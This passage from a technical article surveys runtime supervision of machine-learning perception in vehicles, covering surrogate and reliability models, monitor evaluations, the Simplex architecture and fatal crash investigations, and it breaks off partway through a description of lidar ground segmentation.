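# Runtime supervision of machine-learning perception in vehicles with surrogate models

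## Why vehicle perception is supervised at runtime

Runtime supervision is a safety technique for cars, trains and aircraft that use machine learning to interpret sensor data. A large neural network, the main model, detects road users and obstacles. A much simpler model, the surrogate, runs beside it and does all or part of the same job. Software compares the two results, and if they differ too much, it stops the vehicle from acting on the main model's prediction. The surrogate, the comparison and the rule for accepting or rejecting predictions form the supervisor.

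Vehicle perception is supervised at runtime because the usual methods of software safety don't work for neural networks. Engineers normally check safety-critical software against a written specification, partly by reading the code. Englund, Borg and Duran (2017), in *SMILE*, the final report of a Swedish research project on machine learning in vehicles, noted that these networks often have hundreds of millions of weights, and that neither code review nor exhaustive safety analysis works on them. A surrogate model is less capable than the main model, but people can work out in advance what it will and won't detect.

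### What a perception network computes

The main model receives a camera frame as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, or about six million for a two-megapixel frame. The network passes these through many layers, and its output depends on its task. An object detector produces a list of boxes, each with a class (car, pedestrian, bicycle) and a score between 0 and 1. Driving software adds a distance and a speed to each box, often using radar or lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel.

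In a conventional design, the software that plans the vehicle's path uses only this list, not the image behind it. A missed detection is an obstacle that is absent from the list. If a pedestrian is missed, the planner acts as if the pedestrian were not there. The term can also cover an obstacle that is listed with a class or motion so wrong that the planner discounts it. A false alarm is a hazard on the list where the road is clear. False alarms can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway for an overhead sign may well cause a crash behind it.

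### What testing and proof leave open

Developers test a network on labelled images kept out of its training. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) cite the leading scores of the time as close to 91% of images correctly classified on ImageNet and a mean average precision of around 63% on COCO, a standard collection for object detection. Newer networks may score higher, but a camera at 30 frames per second delivers 108,000 frames in an hour, so even an error rate of one in a thousand means about a hundred wrong frames. Most of them will do no harm, since the next frame corrects them, but an average test score can't be used to identify the harmful ones.

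Vehicle perception also lacks a complete specification to test against. Ferreira and colleagues contrast it with a mobile robot in a factory, where the rule that the robot must not collide with a human becomes a simple comparison between its braking distance and the distance a laser measures. For a camera, nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values amount to a pedestrian. The training examples serve as the definition instead, and they cover a small part of what can happen on a road.

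Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has some property, also lacks a definition of a pedestrian to check a network against. Researchers can typically prove only local properties, such as that no change below a certain size to one particular image will alter the network's answer. Even simple properties can take a long time to check because the problem is NP-complete, which means that with every known method, computing time grows extremely fast in the worst case. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reported that successful proofs covered only small sets of inputs. Tools may have improved since then, but faster tools wouldn't supply the missing definition.

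Vehicles also encounter inputs unlike the training data. A network trained on Cityscapes, a well-known set of street scenes, has no class for a dog, so it cannot correctly classify one crossing the road. Fog and snow change the whole image. An overturned truck belongs to a familiar class but is in an unfamiliar position, and someone may paint lines on the road to mislead the software. Ferreira and colleagues caution that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones produce errors. They would judge any monitor, including one that detects unfamiliar inputs, by the wrong predictions it catches. The network's own confidence score is a poor guide to these errors, because networks can give wrong answers with high scores.

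### Three fatal crashes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car, a Volvo XC90 converted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds, and the software changed the class to "other". The class then alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

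The changes of class mattered because the software used an object's earlier positions to estimate where it was going, and discarded those positions every time the class changed. It treated anything in the class "other" as standing still. The planner therefore received a series of apparently new objects, each either static or travelling along the next lane. The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in out of concern about false alarms. The car was doing about 39 mph when it struck her. The human operator had been looking down until about a second before the impact, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to react.

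In the Tempe crash, a supervisor that checked only whether an object was present could have missed the error. The sensors had registered an object for more than five seconds, and a surrogate that reported the same object would have matched the main system's output. To expose the error, the supervisor would also have had to compare how the two systems tracked the woman's movement across the road.

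The crash also happened inside the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Uber had restricted its Tempe tests to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow. The road that night was dry and had street lighting.

The car also had Volvo's own, simpler automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said this was because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module couldn't rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's walk, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash, by the time road tests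 resumed in December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, left Volvo's braking on and dropped the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it tested at no more than 25 mph.

The other two crashes happened about a week apart in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode, which still requires the driver to watch the road, hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph without braking. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) has fuller data for Philadelphia, where the camera system registered no threat. The software that combines radar and camera data detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with low confidence, and did not request emergency braking. The investigators think the detection most likely came from radar alone.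 Radar can mistake an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle, so manufacturers hesitate to make cars brake based on radar alone. Because of a similar concern about false alarms, Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when traveling above 65 mph.

The NTSB attributed both crashes primarily to the drivers and named the car's inability to detect and respond to the obstacle as a contributing factor only in San Antonio. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, probably using her phone, and driving about 27 mph over the limit. Still, two sources disagreed in the Philadelphia crash, and a rule resolved the disagreement by taking no action. By then the choice made little difference, because full braking for 0.4 seconds takes less than 10 mph off a car's speed. To be useful, a disagreement has to appear while the vehicle still has room to slow down.

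Bansal and colleagues found the same kind of fault in four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the one in Tempe. In the other three, the driving system failed to detect a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a fixed barrier). Four crashes are too few to show how common the fault is.

### One frame through the arrangement

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a car is driving through a city at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second. The main model processes a camera frame and returns two objects: another car 40 metres ahead and a cyclist at the right-hand kerb. For the planner, this output means the lane is free for 40 metres.

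The surrogate processes data from the same moment. It could be a small network trained to imitate the main model, or an independent program, such as one that groups lidar points into obstacles by their geometry. In this example, it is the lidar program, which can't distinguish a cyclist from a post but reports three obstacles, including one 22 metres ahead in the vehicle's own lane. When the two lists are matched by position, the car and the cyclist appear in both, but the obstacle at 22 metres is missing from the main model's list.

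The unmatched obstacle lies in the car's path, so the supervisor rejects the prediction, and the vehicle may not use it for any safety-relevant action. The car then carries out a fallback. Here it might brake for the surrogate's obstacle; in other designs it might slow down or ask a driver to take over. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop, which leaves a little over half a second for all the computing and for the brakes to respond. If all three obstacles had matched, the supervisor would have accepted the prediction and the car would have driven on.

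The car also stores the frame with both outputs, and someone reviews it later. The reviewer may find a child in a dark coat whom the main model missed. The frame can then go into the training data for the next development cycle, the round of collecting data, training, verifying and releasing that leads to a new version. If the obstacle was only a cloud of steam, the main model was right and the car braked unnecessarily. This is a false rejection, and the surrogate needs work. The worst case is a shared error, in which both models overlook the child. Because they agree, the supervisor accepts the output and the car stores no frame for review.

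Acceptance rate and residual error rate summarise how a supervisor performs. If it handles 100,000 predictions and lets 98,000 through, its acceptance rate is 98%. If 49 of those 98,000 are wrong, its residual error rate is 0.05%. The two figures need to be read together, because a supervisor could avoid all residual errors by rejecting every prediction, but the car would then never move.

### Other monitors, and where the idea came from

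Surrogates are one of several kinds of runtime monitor. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by what they observe. Some examine the input, for example by reconstructing the image and measuring the error. Others record the range of values that each neuron in a hidden layer took during training and raise an alert when a new frame produces a value outside that range. A third group checks the output, including its confidence and consistency. The survey concludes that no single monitor covers all the risks, because input monitors struggle with subtle problems, internal ones often need a lot of computing power, and output monitors are vulnerable to errors the network makes with high confidence. A surrogate fits best in the output group, but it is less vulnerable to these errors because it provides a second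 answer and doesn't have to rely on the main model's confidence score. The evidence for the whole field is thinner than the number of methods suggests, since half of the sixteen methods the survey tabulates used MNIST or CIFAR-10 in their tests, and these datasets contain tiny images that are very different from road scenes.

The idea of guarding a capable component with a simpler one comes from control software. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler controller that engineers can trust takes over when safety requires it. Bansal and colleagues explain that two different controllers are better than two copies of one because copies share the same algorithmic faults. In the similar doer/checker design, an elaborate "doer" computes an action and a simpler "checker" can block it. Perception needs a further safeguard because, as Ferreira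 and colleagues observe, traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often rely on its picture of the surroundings without checking it. If that picture omits a pedestrian, the checker cannot detect the danger to that person. Perception Simplex, among other designs, therefore adds a second obstacle detector to the safety part.

Ferreira and colleagues argue that the plain detector is not enough on its own, and give emergency braking as an example. A car should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow a little for a moving vehicle, and a basic laser signal doesn't distinguish between them. A car that stopped for every object would be of little use.

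In 2017, the SMILE project combined several of these pieces in a proposed "safety cage". Englund and colleagues planned a monitor that would watch the perception network's input, reject cases of high uncertainty and trigger a safe action, such as a reduced driving mode run by deterministic algorithms. They hoped that developers could build the complex network under ordinary quality management while the simple cage met the strict safety requirements, possibly with a formal proof. They noted that the flagged images could also guide the collection of new training data. At that stage, the cage was a research plan with no test results. A cage that only watches for uncertainty produces no perception output of its own, so it is less like a surrogate than like a reliability model, which predicts whether the main model can be trusted in the current conditions.

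Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Englund and colleagues use "safety supervisor" as another word for the cage, while Ferreira and colleagues list safety kernels, safety managers, safety bags and emergency layers. Schotschneider and colleagues add "safeguard", and Bansal's group uses "safety layer". In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) use "interpretable surrogate models" for a category of explanation methods, which they separate from "interpretable monitoring". The same label can refer to a second obstacle detector in one paper and a simple uncertainty threshold in another, so readers have to check what the component computes.

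## How a surrogate model is built

Developers can build the simple model in a supervisor in three ways. They can train it to reproduce the main model's outputs, which gives an imitation surrogate. They can build an independent surrogate from separate labels, a separate sensor or physical rules. Or they can train a reliability model, which only predicts whether the main model is likely to be right in the current conditions. The meaning of an alarm depends on which method they chose.

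| | Inputs | Training target | Output | Typical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation surrogate | Concepts or scene variables from the same frame | The main model's outputs | The main model's prediction, often in coarser form | Decision tree, rule set, linear model |
| Independent surrogate | Another sensor, or the same image | Human labels, or none if engineers write the rules | Part of the perception task | Geometric rules, small classifier |
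| Reliability model | Weather, light, image quality, or the image itself | A record of where the main model was right or wrong | An alarm or a level of trust | Fuzzy rules, small network, Markov model |

### Training a copy

To build an imitation surrogate, developers run the finished main model on a large set of frames and store its outputs, which take the place of human labels. They then pick a simple type of model, such as a decision tree with at most fifty end points, and search for the version that deviates least from the stored outputs. If f is the main model and g the surrogate, training minimises

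(1/N) · Σ L(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))

over all the simple models allowed. Here N is the number of frames, xᵢ is one frame and L is a penalty that grows with the difference between the two outputs. The true content of the frame doesn't appear in the formula. This makes the method cheap, because it works on footage that nobody has labelled.

The measure of success is fidelity, the share of frames on which the surrogate and the main model agree. Fidelity is different from accuracy. Suppose that on a yes/no question the main model is right 95% of the time and the surrogate agrees with it 95% of the time. The surrogate's accuracy could then be anywhere from 90%, if it disagrees only where the main model is right, to 100%, if it disagrees only where the main model is wrong.

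*A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) describes a neural-network copy of a lidar detector, built so that a simulator doesn't have to generate detailed laser scans. The researchers scored the copy against the detector's outputs, counting only objects within 50 metres because more distant ones rarely affect the car. They also tested it in a scenario where a vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a parked car, and measured when and how hard the simulated car braked. Such a test is more informative about safety than average agreement, because a copy can match the original on 99% of frames and still differ on the few that should trigger the brakes.

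Surrogates built for simulators usually can't supervise a vehicle on the road. In *GAS* (2022), a surrogate replaces the perception part of a simulated vehicle that drives between two rows of crops and hits the stems if it deviates by more than 0.228 metres. The surrogate takes the vehicle's true position from the simulator and estimates the perception network's likely output. A real vehicle has to estimate its position through perception, so it can't supply the true position that this surrogate needs.

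### From pixels to concepts

A surrogate that runs in the vehicle must start from sensor data, but a decision tree works poorly on raw pixels. Each yes/no test in the tree would compare one of the roughly six million numbers in a two-megapixel image with a threshold. A tree twenty tests deep uses at most twenty of those numbers for any one image, yet it can have more than a million end points. A pedestrian who moves half a metre to the side appears on different pixels, so the tree needs other branches to find them. Even a tree with high fidelity would be of little use, because an engineer can't tell from a test such as "red value at row 412, column 980, above 87" what hazard it covers.

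Surrogates usually work on inputs that people can understand. These can be scene variables, such as the distance to the next vehicle or the amount of rain, or concepts, which are visible features such as a wheel or a leg. A concept bottleneck model computes a score for each concept and then derives the class from these scores alone. If it classifies a shape as a person, an engineer can check whether it found a head and legs. The step from image to concepts still needs a neural network, though, so only the step from concepts to class is simple.

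Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, trained a surrogate model, the student, to imitate a black-box classifier, the teacher. A separate sparse autoencoder supplies a large pool of candidate concepts by splitting the image network's internal activity into recurring patterns. The student gains one concept per round. Each round fits the student to the teacher's outputs using the concepts chosen so far, picks the images with the largest remaining error, and finds regions that influenced the teacher's output but not the student's. It then adds whichever concept active in those regions best explains the error. The rounds stop when, for example, the student's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's. This leaves a few dozen concepts, few enough for a person to check their names.

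Stammer and colleagues trained the final predictor on the true labels, so the result is not a pure imitation surrogate. It uses the same image network as its teacher, so neither can use anything that network misses. They tested it on classifying whole images and text, such as dog breeds, skin lesions and news articles, but not on road scenes, where a system also has to locate each object.

### What a copy inherits

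When an imitation surrogate disagrees with the main model, the approximation has failed on that frame, but the main model may well be right. Suppose the surrogate has a fidelity of 95% and the main model is wrong on 1% of 10,000 frames. The two models will disagree on 500 frames, but the main model will be wrong on only 100, so if every disagreement leads to a rejection, at least 400 rejections will be false. This minimum assumes that the surrogate disagrees with the main model on all 100 errors. In practice it will miss many of them, because it was trained to reproduce the main model's outputs, including the wrong ones.

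Higher fidelity reduces false rejections but makes the surrogate less useful as a check. A perfect copy would never disagree with the main model, so the supervisor would accept every prediction and the residual error rate would equal the main model's own error rate.

A surrogate that copies the main model faithfully also copies its shortcuts. If the main model has learned to recognise pedestrians partly by the stripes of a crosswalk, its outputs will be less reliable for people who cross elsewhere, and a surrogate trained on those outputs will learn the same weakness. Kuznietsov and colleagues mention a study that found a bias towards missing pedestrians who are children or have darker skin. When the main model misses a child, an imitation surrogate's training data shows that stretch of road as empty.

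Surrogate models seem more useful before release than at runtime. An engineer who reads a small decision tree used as a surrogate and finds the branch "no crosswalk, therefore no pedestrian" has found a fault in the main model and can collect training data to correct it. The best argument for runtime use is that a surrogate is trained to match the main model only on familiar frames, so the two may disagree on an unfamiliar scene, and the disagreement would be a warning. That is plausible, but a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs does the same thing more directly.

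### Shrinking the task

An independent surrogate avoids this inheritance because its developers don't use the main model's outputs as a target. It still has to perform well without that help, so developers give it a smaller job that doesn't require another large network. The main model has to work out what every object is, where it is and how it is moving, but knowing whether something solid is in the vehicle's path is enough to avoid most collisions.

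For a car that needs 25 metres to stop, including its reaction time, the developers mark out a corridor 25 metres long and 2.5 metres wide and divide it into 250 squares with half-metre sides. The surrogate has to determine whether anything stands above the road surface in each square. With a sensor that measures distance directly, a geometric rule can do this, as the lidar obstacle check in Perception Simplex does. The rule marks a square as occupied whether it contains a cyclist, a post or a fallen sofa, so the developers don't have to collect thousands of training images of each kind of object.

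The smaller task leaves many errors unchecked. A surrogate that reports only occupied squares can't detect a misread traffic light or, as in the Tempe crash, a wrong estimate of where a person is heading. Developers therefore have to decide which of the main model's errors are dangerous enough to check.

If an independent surrogate and the main model disagree about the same place at the same moment, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, but it is much stronger evidence than a disagreement with a copy of the main model. Agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two models fail for different reasons, and low sun can make both models fail if they use the same camera.

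Some independent checks test each object the main model proposes instead of producing their own list. Keser (2023) defines a network's plausibility as the degree to which its outputs fit established domain knowledge or expected behaviour. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) turns this kind of knowledge into four functions. Each function compares a proposed 3D object with one piece of prior knowledge and returns a number, called an energy, that helps decide whether the object is plausible. The check also uses data from another sensor. It is meant to remove false alarms, and it cannot catch a pedestrian the main model misses because it only tests objects that model proposes.

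### A concept check for object detectors

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, built a similar check from a concept bottleneck model. It is an independent surrogate rather than an imitation surrogate, even though it assigns the same classes as the detector, because they trained it on the human labels of Broden, a collection of images with annotated object parts. It still uses the same camera image as the detector and depends on the detector's boxes.

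For each box the detector draws, the check cuts out that part of the image and resizes it. A filter then converts the cut-out into a single-channel picture of edges, which is meant to stay the same when the lighting or colours change. A small network, ResNet-18, scores ten concepts, five for people (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five for cars (wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate). A second network, with three layers, turns the ten scores into a class, and the check raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's.

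On clean Broden images, the version with the filter was slightly less accurate than a plain concept model, with 87.4% against 89.3% for people and 90.3% against 91.4% for cars. The filter made a large difference on degraded images. In simulated fog, the plain model's accuracy for people fell to 34.6%, while the filtered version's was still 84.7%. The plain model scored between 33% and 36% for people under all nine kinds of degradation, from extra brightness to snow. Such similar scores for such different images suggest that it was giving a default answer, so it is a weak baseline.

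The filtered version also had trouble with snow, reaching 65.4% for people and 77.9% for cars at the middle of five severity levels. If it performed that way on the road, it would contradict many correct detections of pedestrians on snowy days. Keser and colleagues list discarding the detection as one possible response to an alarm. A vehicle that discarded a correct detection of a pedestrian because of a mistaken alarm would be worse off than one with no check at all.

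According to the researchers, the filter also rules out biases based on colour, including skin colour. An imitation surrogate would instead learn any bias in the detector's outputs. The check could detect hallucinated objects in driving images without further training, but it needed fine-tuning on a few examples from the new setting to detect false alarms in general.

The check is readable only to the extent that its concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, and recent work gives reasons to doubt that they do. Keser and colleagues trained both halves of their model together. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that models trained this way can leak information, so that the score for "leg" also carries hints about the class that have nothing to do with legs. The paper proposes connecting the concept detector to a different final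 classifier, trained for the same list of concepts. A large drop in accuracy after the swap suggests that the original classifier relied on extra information that the original detector had encoded in the scores.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models that attach concepts to a finished network. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, they found that even random, meaningless "concepts" can lead to competitive accuracy. A network's internal activity for an image is a long list of numbers, but these may vary in only a limited number, m, of independent directions. Under certain assumptions, m random combinations of the numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole list. The final classifier can then recover the list from the concept scores and apply the original network's decision rule. The model of Keser and colleagues has only ten concepts, which leaves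 less room for this, and its concept scores were right on 90% to 95% of the Broden test images.

But Schmalwasser and colleagues also warn that concepts may no longer match what they are supposed to detect when the images used to teach them look different from those in the actual task. This problem affects Broden directly. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. One should trust the concepts less the more easily the classifier succeeds.

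Keser and colleagues regard it as an advantage that their check needs no changes when developers update the detector, but an update may still make the check less useful. Strigini and Bondavalli argue in *impact of machine learning on safety monitors* that further training of a neural network could in theory make an error checker less effective, if the training removed mainly the errors that the checker would have caught.

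### Learning where the main model fails

To build a reliability model, developers first need labelled data that shows where the main model was right and where it was wrong. The reliability model learns to predict those errors and does not identify what is on the road. An alarm means that errors are common in conditions like the present ones. The current prediction may still be correct, and the alarm does not supply a better one.

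Researchers at the universities of York and Oxford created such a record by damaging good images on purpose. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in seven steps and illustrates it with a network that classifies traffic signs.

1. The developers list what could degrade the input, here haze and blur, and write a formula for each. For haze, every pixel becomes (1 − ε) times its old value plus ε times the colour of the haze. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only haze is left. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.
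2. They apply every combination of strengths to a set of clean images, in this case from a German traffic sign collection. With five levels of each effect, 100 images would become 25 sets of 100.
3. They run the main model on each set and record its accuracy.
4. They label each set by comparing its accuracy with thresholds from the safety analysis. Accuracy above 90% might mean normal operation, and accuracy below 20% an emergency stop.
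5. They merge the labelled sets and divide them into training and development data.
6. They train a second network to predict the safety level from the image.
7. They test this network, if possible on images from another source.

Only the combined effect on the image matters, so the monitor doesn't have to identify whether rain, fog or a greasy lens caused it. But each label describes a whole set of images. If the main model classifies 85% of a set correctly, those images get the same label as the 15% it gets wrong. The monitor therefore learns which conditions are bad but can't pick out an individual error in good conditions. It also covers only the kinds of damage on the developers' list, which in this example would leave out a sticker on a sign.

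The York monitor is itself a neural network, so it is hard to analyse. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) used fuzzy rules for their reliability model so that people could read it. They ran YOLOv5x6, a publicly available object detector, on 8,753 images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. They described each image by eight properties: weather, type of scene, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness, and yes/no entries for blur and low contrast. The target was 1 if the detector had made an error, defined in this study as missing an object, and 0 otherwise.

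Training groups similar images into clusters, each with a typical example at its centre. An image's degree of membership in a cluster is 1 / (1 + d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the typical example and σ is the spread of the cluster. The degree is 1 at the centre, 0.5 at a distance of σ and close to 0 far away. Each cluster has one rule, such as "if the conditions resemble this example, expect the detector to be reliable". Salvi and colleagues obtained ten rules from 6,127 training images. Eight predicted that the detector would be reliable. The other two predicted errors, one for very dark city streets on clear nights and one for overcast city streets by day with a certain mix of brightness, contrast and clearness.

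They then added these two cases to a description of the operational design domain as exclusions that a safety engineer can read and question. This is the most convincing part of the study. A car would still need its own way to determine the weather and the type of scene, which in the experiment came from the dataset's labels.

Even in the conditions that the rules classed as reliable, the estimated rate of missed objects was about 23% per frame. For a safety argument, Salvi and colleagues multiplied this rate by the chance that a frame shows a stopped car ahead, and assumed that every miss leads to a crash. The result was 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about one every three minutes at ten frames per second. The real figure would be far lower, since they say a crash takes more than a dozen misses in a row, so the bound is too loose to be of much use in judging safety.

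The rules were also tested as a runtime monitor on validation images from inside the permitted domain. Safety gain is the share of images on which the monitor flagged a real error, residual hazard is the share on which it missed one, and availability cost is the share on which it raised a false alarm.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
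| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |

The fuzzy monitor caused the fewest false alarms because it rarely raised any alarms. It caught about 4% of the errors. Its acceptance rate was about 97% and its residual error rate about 41%, almost the same as with no monitor. Its alarms were correct slightly more than half the time, a little better than chance. In a second test, which counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, the fuzzy monitor's safety gain was zero. The neural network caught most of those misses but raised false alarms on 77% of the images.

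The abstract nonetheless claims that the monitor improved safety more than other monitors did while maintaining availability. Salvi and colleagues say the gain was low because little was left to catch inside the permitted domain, but a residual hazard of almost 40% suggests otherwise. The figures are also questionable, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47. The second test also seems to include only about a dozen dangerous images. Although the study shows that people can read a monitor of this kind, it doesn't show that the monitor makes a car safer.

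The results look somewhat better in aviation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied the same three measures to a camera system for landing aircraft, using 2,212 images. Without a monitor, the residual hazard was 0.202. Combining a monitor of the operational design domain with one for unfamiliar inputs reduced the hazard by a little over a third, to 0.127, but lowered availability by 0.275. On ordinary images, monitors aimed at the main model's own errors achieved similar reductions with a much smaller loss of availability, but they did badly on corrupted images. The study therefore recommends filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first.

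### Warnings that come early enough

All of these monitors judge one image at a time, but a vehicle may need several seconds of warning. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) requires monitors to give such warning, and argues that they should follow both the main model's outputs and the vehicle's situation. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes how to learn monitors that predict from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain.

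*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on the ground. The monitor must estimate the probability that the plane will come too close to a vehicle within a given number of steps. It receives only noisy camera readings, so it relies on a hidden Markov model, which describes how the true situation can change between steps and which readings each situation tends to produce.

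The researchers estimate the probabilities in this model from simulated runs. A limited number of runs can't determine the exact values, so they store a range for each probability, such as 0.1 to 0.3, and the monitor reports the highest risk possible within those ranges. They prove that if the true probabilities lie inside the ranges, the monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor would with the same readings. To narrow the ranges, they test the model against the system and refine it where it performs worst. In their benchmarks, these monitors outperformed monitors trained directly on the data without a model of the system. Engineers still have to specify the possible situations in advance, and the proof applies to a real runway only if the simulation resembles it closely enough.

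### Building a simple model from failures

Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, also refine a model where it fails, but their model describes the errors of the perception system. For each true situation, the model gives a range of outputs that the perception system might produce. The researchers first design a controller that assumes perfect perception. A program then searches for simulated drives in which this controller causes an accident. The researchers group these failures, called counterexamples, into clusters. For each cluster, they draw one straight line below the observed outputs and one above, and the space between the lines becomes the new range. They design the next controller to be safe for every output within the ranges, then repeat the search.

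In one of two tests, a car had to brake for traffic cones that a neural network detected in the camera image. It could not brake as hard as possible because another car was following closely. The controller relied on the network's distance estimate only below a certain limit, and above it slowed the car to a moderate speed. The first design set the limit at 25 metres. The search found cases in which the network placed the cones within that limit when they were much further away, so the car braked sharply and the one behind ran into it. After an update, the search found only a few failures, all involving a broken-down car of nearly the same colour as the cones. The final design set the limit at 16.5 metres, and the search found no more accidents. Reaching that design took 40 counterexamples, compared with 11 in the other test, which was on lane keeping.

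The finished model is easy to read, and shows, for example, that the network may fail to detect cones more than 35.2 metres away. Because the model starts from the true distance, a vehicle can't use it directly as a surrogate, but the vehicle can use the resulting rule to ignore estimates of 16.5 metres or more. That rule works like a very simple reliability model. If the vehicle also had a radar measurement of the distance, it could check whether the network's output fell inside the expected range. An output outside that range would mean that the radar was wrong or that the network had made an error the search never found.

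Such errors probably exist. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that finding no further counterexamples doesn't prove that the controller is safe. Their model also assumes zero error outside the clusters, so it treats the network as perfect wherever the search has found no failure.

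## What can be proved about a surrogate

A surrogate is verifiable if its developers can define what it has to detect, list constraints on the sensors and the surroundings, and prove that it meets the definition whenever those constraints hold. Bansal and colleagues did all three for the lidar obstacle detector in Perception Simplex, so that detector is a good case for judging how useful such a proof is.

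A proof about a surrogate holds only while its constraints are met. A lidar detector, for example, needs air clear enough for laser pulses to reach an obstacle and return. In thick smoke, the surrogate may still detect the obstacle, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

An interpretable model isn't necessarily verifiable. Anyone can read a decision tree with ten branches, but reading it doesn't prove that it detects every pedestrian in the car's path. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) replace a vision network with a simple model for analysis. They assess separately whether the vehicle is provably safe with the simple model, whether a designer can understand that model, and how closely it matches the real network.

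Testing gives a different kind of assurance from proof, because it measures how often a model was right on a sample. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Any change to the software would invalidate that evidence. Engineers also have to recheck a proof after a change, but they don't have to repeat the driving.

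### A smaller requirement

Perception Simplex counts an obstacle as detected if the surrogate correctly determines the obstacle's distance and a line on the road that the car can't cross without hitting it. The line passes through the obstacle's nearest point to the sensor, at right angles to the direction from the sensor to that point, and is as wide as the obstacle appears from the car.

Both may contain errors within set limits. If the surrogate places an obstacle too close, the car brakes early, which is uncomfortable but doesn't cause a collision with that obstacle. Placing it too far away is dangerous, so Bansal and colleagues, in their test on recorded data, allowed an overestimate of at most 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance, or 1.1 metres at 20 metres. The detected obstacles also had to cover at least 75% of the line.

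The requirement leaves out the obstacle's class. Bansal and colleagues justify this by describing a drive as a series of positions that must end at a destination without entering any of the obstacle areas O₁, …, O_M. A position is outside all of these areas exactly when it is outside their union. The car therefore needs to know only which space is blocked, and it can ignore an obstacle completely hidden behind a wall it has already detected.

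This argument works best for a single moment. The areas may move, so to avoid them two seconds from now, the car has to predict where they will be. Knowing an object's class helps, because a pedestrian at the kerb may step forward and a post will not. Bansal and colleagues accept that classes are valuable for prediction and planning but leave them out of the minimum needed to avoid collisions.

A slower vehicle may need even less. The safety monitor in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) is designed for a small rover that can only move forward. It reduces each lidar scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side.

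### Telling an obstacle from the road

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each fixed at its own angle. In any one direction, the lasers produce a column of points, and the lowest laser hits the road closest to the car. On a flat road, a line from one point to the next is horizontal. Once the beams reach something upright, the line turns sharply upwards. Depth Clustering, the existing algorithm that Bansal and colleagues chose, uses this change of angle to separate obstacles from the ground:

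1. It assumes that the lowest point in the column is on the ground.
2. It calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next one up. If the points differ by Δz in height and Δx in horizontal distance, the slope is arctan(Δz/Δx).
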